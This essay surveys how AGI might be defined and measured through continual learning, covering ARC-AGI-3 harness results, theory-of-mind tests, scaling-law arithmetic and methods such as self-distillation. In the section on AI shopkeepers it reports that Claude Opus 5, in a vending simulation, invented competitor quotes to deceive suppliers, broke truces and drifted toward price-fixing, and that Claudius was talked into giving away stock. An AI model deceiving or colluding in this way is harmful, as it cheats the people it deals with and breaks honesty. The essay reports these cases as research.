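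*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same idea to machine-learning research. An agent works on a series of research problems, forming hypotheses, running code and choosing a final solution within a fixed budget. The evaluation covers how experience from earlier problems affects where the agent starts, what it explores and how good its final result is. This is probably more relevant to concerns about automating AI research than a test of whether a system remembers limericks.

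### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It fits his idea of intelligence as efficient learning more closely than the other benchmarks do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and try to make every game different from existing ones. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the basics by trial and error, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

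To score each level, the testers divide the number of actions a fairly good human player took by the number the AI took, then square the result. If the human took ten actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels have more weight, and levels the AI does not complete score zero. Thinking does not lower the score, so the score measures how much experience in the game a player needs, not how much computing power.

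Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest of the leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the models that followed in spring, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | When | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
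| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two setups use the same model and the same games but differ in the harness, the software around the model, and especially in what the harness preserves from one action to the next.

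### What the adapted setup preserves

A model like GPT-6 Astra reasons privately before it chooses an action, but the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discards this reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model can still see its past moves and the short notes it wrote alongside them. Once this history exceeds 175,000 characters, the software deletes the oldest part. As a result, the model has to work out much of the game again with each action.

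The adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's own products already worked this way. When OpenAI made these two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The public games are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

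The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that much of its thinking in the standard setup went into regaining progress it had lost. Its score in that setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort setting, which users can choose. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including "none".

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is a fair warning about comparing scores from different setups, but it gives the harness too much credit. Some harnesses do supply the intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers who built it had studied a few of the public games and put useful strategies into the software, which worked only on games they happened to fit. The adapted setup for Astra preserves what the model itself has worked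 out and contains no strategies for the games.

ARC Prize said in a reply reported by The Decoder that a standard setup, without any company's special settings, makes comparisons between models fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the people who took the test could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapted setup seems more appropriate for comparing models with people. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups.

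Models' scores with the plain setup have also risen, from under 1% in May to 70.3% in November. GPT-6 Astra did this partly by writing compact notes in a shorthand it invented as it went, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned.

The model's weights don't change in either setup. Everything it learns about a game is in its context, as notes, a record of moves or preserved reasoning, and this was enough for it to learn as efficiently as people do. But a record of events was a poor substitute for the conclusions the model had drawn from them. If Maria lost her memory every night and kept only a list of her orders, she would have to work out again each morning why she had stopped buying from a supplier.

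### How the best scores compare with people

At its highest effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

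People often say that humans can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is better than a typical person's.

The AI is much less efficient with money. The adapted run at the highest effort works out to about $315 per game, whereas human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Counting actions therefore leaves out a large part of what the learning cost, though this gap may close as models get cheaper.

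Action counts also leave out practice. A developer can train a model on thousands of invented games, which in Chollet's terms would increase its priors and make its learning look faster than it was. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something similar happened with the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their number code for colours in its reasoning even though nobody had told it the code. To make such practice harder, the designers keep most of the new games private and make them unlike the public ones. Practice can matter even without cheating, since people who have played a lot of computer games also start with an advantage.

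ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that the best models can learn an unfamiliar small world by acting in it. It tests real-time updating but not lifelong accumulation. A person can finish a game in about 20 minutes, and because the designers try to make every game different, remembering one would help little with the next. Unlike most jobs, the games also have fixed rules and goals, and there is always a way to win.

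### Six months in the same job

None of these benchmarks follows a system through months of work in one place. The storage tasks of Hendrycks and colleagues simulate at most about a week, and *Continual Learning Exam* has only five assignments in a series. Asawa and colleagues use sequences that are mostly a few dozen problems long. They acknowledge that companies might eventually use an agent for longer than these sequences cover, but say longer sequences would cost more, take more time and be harder to validate.

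Frequent model updates also make it harder to measure what an AI assistant learns on the job. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November. If a hospital started using an assistant in spring and the supplier replaced its model twice by autumn, the assistant's work would probably improve, but much of the improvement would come from the supplier's training rather than from what the assistant learned at the hospital.

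Measuring gain could separate the two. After six months, testers could give the same week's orders to the assistant, with everything it had accumulated, and to a fresh copy of the same model. The difference in performance would show how much the assistant had gained from six months of experience. The test would apply whether that experience was stored in the weights, in notes or in a very long context.

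Deciding what to count would be harder. Some of what Maria knows by her sixth month shows up in ordinary results, such as fewer wrong sizes and late deliveries. But a problem she prevents leaves no record, and a colleague's growing willingness to rely on her is difficult to score. Testers would also need human scores before calling the result human-like. They would have to give the same week's orders to a new buyer and to one who had been at the hospital for six months, and the difference between them might vary a lot from one hospital to the next.

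## Does understanding other people belong in the definition?

Some of what Maria learned at the hospital depended on understanding the people who taught her. When a nurse said only that the large gloves ran small, Maria worked out that the nurse wanted a different size in the next order. One reason to include social modelling in a learning-based definition is that it lets a learner get more out of what other people say and do.

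Very young children learn this way. In a 1995 experiment, Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try to pull apart a toy dumbbell and fail because his hands kept slipping off the ends. When the children got the toy, they usually pulled it apart, although they had never seen anyone do it. Children who instead watched a mechanical device make the same slipping movements pulled the toy apart much less often. The children who watched the adult seem to have copied what he was trying to do rather than his actual movements.

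The case is weaker for language models, which learned most of what they know by predicting text that people wrote. Whatever ability they have to model people came from that training, so they can't have needed it to begin learning. It could still help them learn afterwards, when a user gives them a vague correction.

A second reason to include it is that most jobs require knowing what colleagues and customers want. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex dealings with people. They also say researchers still need to show how each mental ability relates to practical work. This reason has little to do with learning, and someone who defines AGI by performance could accept it just as easily.

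### Two points out of a hundred, or one faculty in ten

Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states "theory of mind". Hendrycks and colleagues count it as part of on-the-spot reasoning and give it 2 of the 100 points in their AGI score. In one of their sample questions, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the system must say whether she knows about the mould. To earn the points, a system must match human accuracy on two published sets of such questions. GPT-4 got neither point and GPT-5 got both.

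Other social abilities appear elsewhere in the framework. Recognising facial expressions comes under vision, and remembering a user's preferences comes under long-term memory storage.

The framework that Burnell and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind lists social cognition as one of ten faculties, covering the reading of social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. It puts learning by watching others under learning instead. For each faculty, testers would measure what share of a representative sample of adults the system outperforms. They would report the ten results separately, so excellent mathematics could not make up for poor social cognition.

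That gives the trait much more weight, but Burnell and colleagues say that good tests of social cognition are scarce. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build tests for the framework. Combining the social skills into one score could also be misleading, because a system that was very bad at cooperation and very good at deception might score about average.

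### From answering questions to acting on the answers

In the classic test of theory of mind, children hear a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. They are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Children who answer "in the basket" understand that Sally can believe something false. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests of this kind without being trained for them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this result with opening the debate about theory of mind in language models.

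Critics replied that the models had probably seen many similar stories. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the tests that should have made them easier. In one story, a bag full of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone who had only read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. This was good evidence that GPT-3.5 didn't understand other people, but much better models have since replaced it.

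A more lasting criticism is that a model may correctly predict what someone will do and then fail to act on the prediction. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sally-Anne* with a game in which two players see the same four words and try to choose the same one without communicating. Each player has a profession. For example, one might be a baker and the other a carpenter, with the words "oven", "saw", "apron" and "year". Both players are told who knows what, and the best choice depends on this information.

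| Who knows the other's job | Best choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | apron | Nearly always succeeds | Succeed less than half the time |
| Only the baker | saw | Nearly always succeeds | Succeed about 20–30% of the time |
| Neither player | year | Struggles without a hint | 10–30% with a hint, almost never without |

If only the baker knows the other player's job, she should choose "saw", because the carpenter has no reason to think of ovens or aprons. Weaker models in her position often chose their own word or the shared one. The hint in the last row was an instruction to think about who the other player is and what they know before choosing.

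Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other 13 models, but most of those were fairly small, so the results are weak evidence of how leading models compare. Gemini also wrote the word lists, which may have helped it. Each model played against a copy of itself, whose choices may be easier to guess than a colleague's. It isn't obvious that people would do well when neither player knows the other's job.

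*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raising a model's scores on theory-of-mind tests makes it better to work with. The researchers applied four score-raising techniques to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, coding or editing. GPT-4o did improve at counselling, but when 100 people compared versions of the models in conversations about problems such as a job crisis, the gains were often too small for them to notice.

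The null result in mathematics is not very surprising, since helping someone with algebra may depend much more on knowing algebra than on knowing what they are thinking. The study is better evidence that training for these tests is a poor way to improve social skills in general. It doesn't rule out that a model with much better social modelling would be more useful.

### Getting to know one person

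It took Maria weeks to find out that the head of surgery marks every request urgent. She could not have worked this out from general social skill, such as the ability to pass false-belief tests about a moved marble. Learning about a particular person requires accumulation as well as social modelling, because the evidence comes in small pieces over months and some of it goes out of date.

There is little evidence on how well AI systems understand other people. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is a poor measure of how well it understands users. There are also anecdotes from workplaces. Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. The case is only indirectly relevant because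 Luna forgot a rule rather than a fact about the employee, but managing someone does involve comparing what they did this week with what they agreed to months ago.

Comparing an experienced assistant with a fresh copy of the same model would work here too. Testers could ask each one which of the surgeon's requests for the next week really could not wait.

### A shopkeeper whom customers try to cheat

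Customers who lie are a harder test, because they choose what the system sees. In an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. In the first phase, in 2025, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

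Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius had newer models, better tools and a customer database. It became much better at honest business and mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also gave it an AI manager to impose discipline, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

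Staff could still fool it. During a vote on what to call the manager, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed this without evidence. After more persuasion, it announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try, and they talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

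Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists running a vending machine while fending off scams among the things AI does worse than almost all humans. That may well have been true of the models tested, but nobody put a human shopkeeper through months of the same scam attempts, and people fall for scams too. Newer models may also be harder to fool.

It is also unclear whether the failures show a poor understanding of people. Anthropic suspects that many of them happened because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, Claudius may have been able to tell that a customer was lying but been too eager to please to act on it.

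Results from a simulated version of the business make this explanation more plausible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiates with suppliers who may be dishonest, and tries to make money. The models themselves often cheat. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors to get better prices from suppliers. It also made agreements with rival sellers and broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. It once recognised that price-fixing might be illegal, but later moved towards a similar arrangement.

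Honesty in this simulation has risen and fallen from one model to the next. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. An invented quote works only if the supplier believes it and fears losing the sale, so using one requires at least a crude understanding of the supplier. But a simulated supplier is probably easier to fool than an experienced sales manager, and the models may behave differently when real people would lose money.

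### Understanding people without caring about them

Persuading or manipulating someone also requires knowing what they believe and want. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion, two of the social skills on their list, could count as harmful capabilities depending on the context, so a high score for social modelling is partly a sign of risk.

The warning could come well before human-like learning. A swindler may need only ten minutes with a stranger, and what they learn about the victim in that time would fit easily in a context window. An AI could become very good at swindling people even if it forgot everyone it met by the next day. A system that had worked with Maria for a year would be more dangerous still, because it would know which colleague's requests she never questions.

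Including social modelling in the definition could also give false comfort, because people tend to associate understanding others with sympathy for them. Steven Byrnes separates the two in his work on brain-like AI. He divides the brain into a learning system, which builds a model of the world from experience, and a steering system, which supplies innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. The learning system can learn to predict people much as it learns to predict the weather, but compassion and caring what one's friends think depend on social instincts in the steering system.

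A developer who reproduced only the learning system could therefore end up with a machine that understood people very well but had no concern for them. *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, a Future of Life Institute interview, covers two ways of supplying the missing motives. In "controlled AGI", designers try to give the system the goals they want it to have, while in "social-instinct AGI" they try to build in drives like those behind human kindness. The second approach has its own difficulties because human social instincts also include envy and spite.

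Today's language models do not have separate learning and steering systems of this kind. Training on human writing, followed by rewards for good answers, shapes both what they can predict about people and how they tend to treat them. Byrnes's distinction still applies to what a test can show, because a perfect score on questions about Sally's marble would not have predicted that Claudius would give things away or that Claude Opus 5 would lie to suppliers. Burnell and colleagues leave such tendencies out of their ten faculties and recommend measuring them separately. For example, evaluators could check whether an AI shopkeeper tells a customer she is owed a refund when it knows she doesn't realise it.

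## Must the weights change, or are notes and long context enough?

An AI shopkeeper could get to know its regular customers in two ways. It could write notes about them and reread the notes before each sale, or its weights could change a little with every sale, much as the connections in a person's brain do. Most current products use notes. If notes are enough, human-like learning will probably arrive gradually, as context windows grow and models get better at deciding what to write down. If the weights have to change, human-like learning is a separate milestone, and AI might do much of the world's work before reaching it.

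### Why one workplace is too little to train on

Changing the weights on the job is difficult mainly because training takes far more data than a single shop or hospital produces. Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, which corresponds to 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, for 18 years. Leading models train on 50,000 to a million times as much.

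Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that sights, sounds and other sensations would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If we take 100 billion for the child and 10 trillion for the model, the model gets only 100 times as much data as the child. Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and that deaf people who rely on reading and sign language take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is a good reply to the idea that people are intelligent because of the sheer quantity of their sensory data. But blind people still hear, touch things and move around, so the reply doesn't show that anyone could learn from words alone what a child learns.

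Patel answers another objection, that evolution did most of the training before the child was born, by arguing that the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Three billion letters of DNA at two bits each come to only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his case. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for the brain's learning process and good goals for it to learn towards. If so, the gap is real and evolution helps explain it, because even a short set of instructions could make learning much more efficient.

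A fairer comparison is probably between an educated adult and a trained model, each learning something new. Patel says the model still learns much less efficiently, since an adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But he is again describing a change to the model's weights. Within a session, models learn much faster. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a model can learn a new notation or a company's coding conventions from a few examples, often about as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer actions than the median human, support this. So the enormous gap in sample efficiency is mostly in training. Models can't yet make what they learn in context permanent without a much slower process.

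### What a bigger model would save

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars need far more practice. Part of the reason may be that the network steering a car has to fit on the car's computer, and small networks need more data than large ones. The gap might close if models were as big as brains. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and that leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights.

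He answers with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The term with *N* is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers estimate *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from hundreds of training runs.

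Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out the best balance by writing *D* in terms of *N* and the budget, then finding the *N* at which the loss stops falling. At that point,

*a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b*

If we call the data term *x*, the size term is therefore *(b/a)x*, and together they add *(1 + b/a)x* to the loss. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term shrinks to nothing, so the data term can rise from *x* to *(1 + b/a)x* without making the model any worse. Because the data term is *B/D^b*, this means that the developer can divide the amount of data by

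*(1 + b/a)^(1/b)*

The answer depends only on *a* and *b*, which several papers have estimated. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original study's charts and found that the study's formula fitted them badly. The original researchers' software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, and the researchers had then rounded the results. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made a separate estimate, assuming that *a* and *b* were equal.

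| Source of the constants | a | b | Data needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 |

Patel's figure of about 10 is a little high but close enough for his argument. A model the size of a brain would reduce the data needed by less than an infinitely large one would. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, 20 times as many weights would cut the data needed by a factor of about four.

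The calculation assumes that the model starts with the best balance of size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on much more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and enlarging such a model would save more data. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, enlarging it would cut the data needed by a factor of about 33, compared with Patel's 10. But the larger model would still need over 2,000 times as many words as a child hears.

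An infinitely large model is also far outside the range of the evidence. The models in the original training runs had at most a little over 16 billion weights, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further it had to extrapolate. The formula also assumes that a model sees each passage only once. Even so, the formula would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands for size alone to close the gap in words. Patel's conclusion that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether" seems right as a description of training.

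Patel acknowledges that the inefficiency matters less for common skills, since developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. But nobody can collect trillions of tokens about the nurses and suppliers at Maria's hospital.

### Fitting six months into the context window

A developer could avoid this by never training on the hospital's data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers the idea that if an employee takes six months to become useful, a developer could put the whole six months into the context window. He then argues against it.

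At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, Maria hears and reads about two million words in 1,000 hours at work. That is perhaps 2.7 million tokens, not much more than the largest context windows now available. But an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a video of everything she saw in those hours would take about a billion.

The main drawback of long context is the memory it uses. For every token in its context, a model stores a set of numbers in a key-value cache, which it looks up when processing later tokens. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes per token of context, while its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per training token, some 35 million times less. This helps explain why models can learn a detail from one mention in context but need many repetitions in training. At that rate, a million tokens of context would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much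 as the weights. Thousands of users can share the same weights, but each needs a separate cache. Newer designs use less memory per token, but the total still grows with everything the model reads.

Developers therefore try to keep most material outside the window. They retrieve notes and documents when these seem relevant, and summarise what no longer fits (compaction). Coding assistants also load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. A newer approach, Context-Folding, trains an agent to do each subtask in a separate branch and bring back only a summary, so it can work with a context about a tenth as long.

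*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and long context are enough for most practical purposes. After every task, the model would write a few short memories, which stay in its context, and detailed documentation, which it looks up when needed. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and each task needs half of it. Ten tasks a day that each leave 1,000 tokens of memories would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens of memories a day, that half would last 500 days.

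This budget looks generous for simple facts like "Order the gloves one size up." If Maria learned 500 lessons in six months and each took 50 tokens to write down, they would fill one fortieth of a million-token window.

Knowing what to record is harder for a model. It has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't already know, and how that copy will react to the notes. Models have also used notes poorly. The essay describes Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, bringing up a note about apples where it was irrelevant. Developers could use reinforcement learning to train both skills. A model would finish a task and write notes, then fresh copies would use those notes to attempt similar and dissimilar tasks. The reward would depend on how well all of them did, with a penalty for length. The essay's author has only sketched this method and hasn't tried it, but it wouldn't require a new kind of model.

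Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks Patel was disappointed by his tools partly because nobody gives a model all the relevant material about their work in a form it can read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything published on Interconnects came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context window, though Lambert had never tried putting it all in one. He expects better systems to produce results that look the same as human learning, even though the systems work very differently.

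Patel gives two main reasons for wanting the learning in the weights. First, people seem to learn by compressing experience into intuitions, which helps them generalise. Maria doesn't remember every delivery, but she has a sense of which suppliers will let her down. Second, he thinks it is wasteful that models don't learn from being used, and compares them to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and thinks the mistakes models make in real organisations would be the most valuable training data.

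The waste is a reason to learn from deployment at some point, but developers can do that when they train the next model, if users permit it. Compression is a better argument for changing the weights, though a summary compresses too. The answer depends on whether text can hold the kind of judgement that Maria has after six months. The best gain on *Continual Learning Bench*, about 25%, came from a model that kept its whole history as text, so text can hold something useful, but that result is weak evidence of where the limit is.

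### Ways to change the weights

Researchers are meanwhile trying to make weight changes cheaper, faster and less likely to erase what a model already knows.

| Method | What changes | When | What it costs to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | A small set of added weights | In a training run before use | A small extra file for each customer |
| Titans | A memory network beside the main model | While the model reads | Extra computation and a separate memory for each user |
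| Hope | Almost all the weights, at different speeds | While the model reads | Extra computation and nearly a whole model for each user |
| On-policy self-distillation | The model's ordinary weights | In training after a session | Nothing extra if users share the new weights, a separate set each if they don't |

Low-rank adapters are already in commercial use, including for Google's Gemini models. A layer of a language model might contain a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or almost 17 million. The developer freezes these weights and trains two thin grids, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original grid. Together the thin grids contain about 65,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original grid. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and points out that no reasonable number of sticky notes would turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.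 An adapter also stays fixed between training runs, so it wouldn't learn from the nurse's remark that afternoon.

Titans, which Google researchers published in December 2024, can learn during use. The main model's weights stay frozen, but a small network beside it serves as long-term memory. As the model reads, this network predicts one piece of information from another. If the result is surprising, meaning that the prediction error requires a large correction, the network adjusts its weights to store the new association. Old associations gradually fade. The main model can query this memory when it reads later passages.

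A Titans model's memory stays the same size however much the model reads. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a version trained for BABILong, a test of combining facts scattered through very long texts, stayed above 90% accuracy even at a million tokens. But the largest Titans model had only 760 million weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size. Learning during use also takes extra computation. And providers save money by processing many users' requests together with the same weights, which is much harder if each user's memory has different weights.

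Nested Learning, published by the same researchers in November 2025, goes further. It describes an ordinary language model as having two extremes of memory. Attention adapts to every token in the context but keeps nothing afterwards, while the weights keep what they learned in training and then stop changing. The paper's model, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at rates between these extremes. The faster blocks pick up new information, and the slower ones are meant to protect older knowledge.

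The most interesting test involved Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. The researchers adapted an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model by replacing some of its frozen layers with these blocks and training it further. They then had it learn to translate the two languages, one after the other, from material in its context. An ordinary model largely forgot how to translate the first language after learning the second, while the version with three speeds of memory did almost as well as if it had studied only one. This is close to what people mean by continual learning, though the test was controlled and covered only two languages.

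Hope was trained from scratch and had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, said he doubted that it would be enough for continual learning.

Models already learn well in context, and on-policy self-distillation is meant to move that learning into the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer. For each token in that answer, training compares the student's probabilities for possible next tokens with the teacher's, and adjusts the weights to bring the student closer to the teacher. Eventually the student behaves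 as though it had seen the demonstration.

For a worker like Maria, the teacher would be a copy of the model with the week's events in its context, and the student would be a copy without them. Patel prefers this to training the model to reproduce a transcript of the week, because being able to recite past events doesn't make someone good at a job. Reinforcement learning usually needs an automatic check that the work was right, but this method doesn't. Since the student practises on its own answers, the changes tend to be small, which should limit forgetting. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes the method's supporters as claiming "near seamless continual learning".

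The method can only pass on what the teacher worked out from its context. A model that misunderstood the week would make the misunderstanding permanent. If the student makes a mistake early in an answer, the teacher's feedback on the rest is of little use. Patel thinks researchers can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

If self-distillation works at scale, the choice between notes and weights becomes much less sharp. A model could learn something quickly in context, keep it in notes for a week and then train it into its weights. This is a little like how many neuroscientists think the human brain learns, with the hippocampus storing new memories quickly and the neocortex changing slowly. Better in-context learning would then also improve weight-based learning.

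Patel also proposes a more speculative way to learn more from scarce experience, which he calls dreaming. A model would build simulations of its workplace and change its weights as it practised in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, probably beats a novice human after each has had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. However, an Atari game is much easier to simulate than a workplace such as a hospital.

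### Could a frozen model learn linear algebra?

Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that no amount of context could replace changes to the weights. His example starts with a network that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by changing its weights, moving at random at first and improving steadily over a million rounds. Suppose someone trains a second network, built like a language model, to predict the player's every move, and then freezes the second network's weights. Byrnes expects this imitator to copy the player's existing tactics well. But if both continued for another ten million moves, he expects only the original to discover tactics that nobody had shown it.

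The original player improves through millions of weight changes, each building on earlier ones. An imitator with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in the temporary calculations it makes while choosing a move. Byrnes grants that a computer with unlimited power could do this by searching every possible program until it found the original learning method, but he thinks a real network has no practical way to do it. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate a person who knows some mathematics, but not the years of study in which that person would create a new branch of it.

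A commenter objected that developers train current models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and Byrnes accepted that he had mixed several claims together. The objection weakens the argument about imitation in his title, since developers could use reinforcement learning to reward a model for learning well from its context. But developers still freeze the weights after training, so the objection doesn't settle whether a frozen model could do what he describes.

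In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers train a language model on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers) and everything derived from it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into the context window and ask hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it had to think.

His reason is that a transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out. The ideas of linear algebra also build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning, before understanding what multiplying by a matrix does. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to work through a whole chain of unfamiliar ideas, so the model writes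 its first token without understanding the book, and its weights are still the same when it writes the second. A human student wouldn't understand the book at first either, but her brain changes as she studies, so in a few weeks the same page makes sense.

The most important reply is that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write a short explanation. That text is then fed in at the first layer, so the conclusion of one long calculation becomes the starting point for the next. The model can repeat this as many times as needed.

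Byrnes answered that the model's explanation would just be more textbook material. Textbooks already explain that a matrix can be thought of as a transformation, and he didn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass through its layers. The commenter still thought such a text might exist. He suggested that a model could learn through reinforcement learning to write explanations suited to itself, try several of them, and notice when one hadn't helped. He conceded that current models were bad at this and that training them to do it might be very inefficient.

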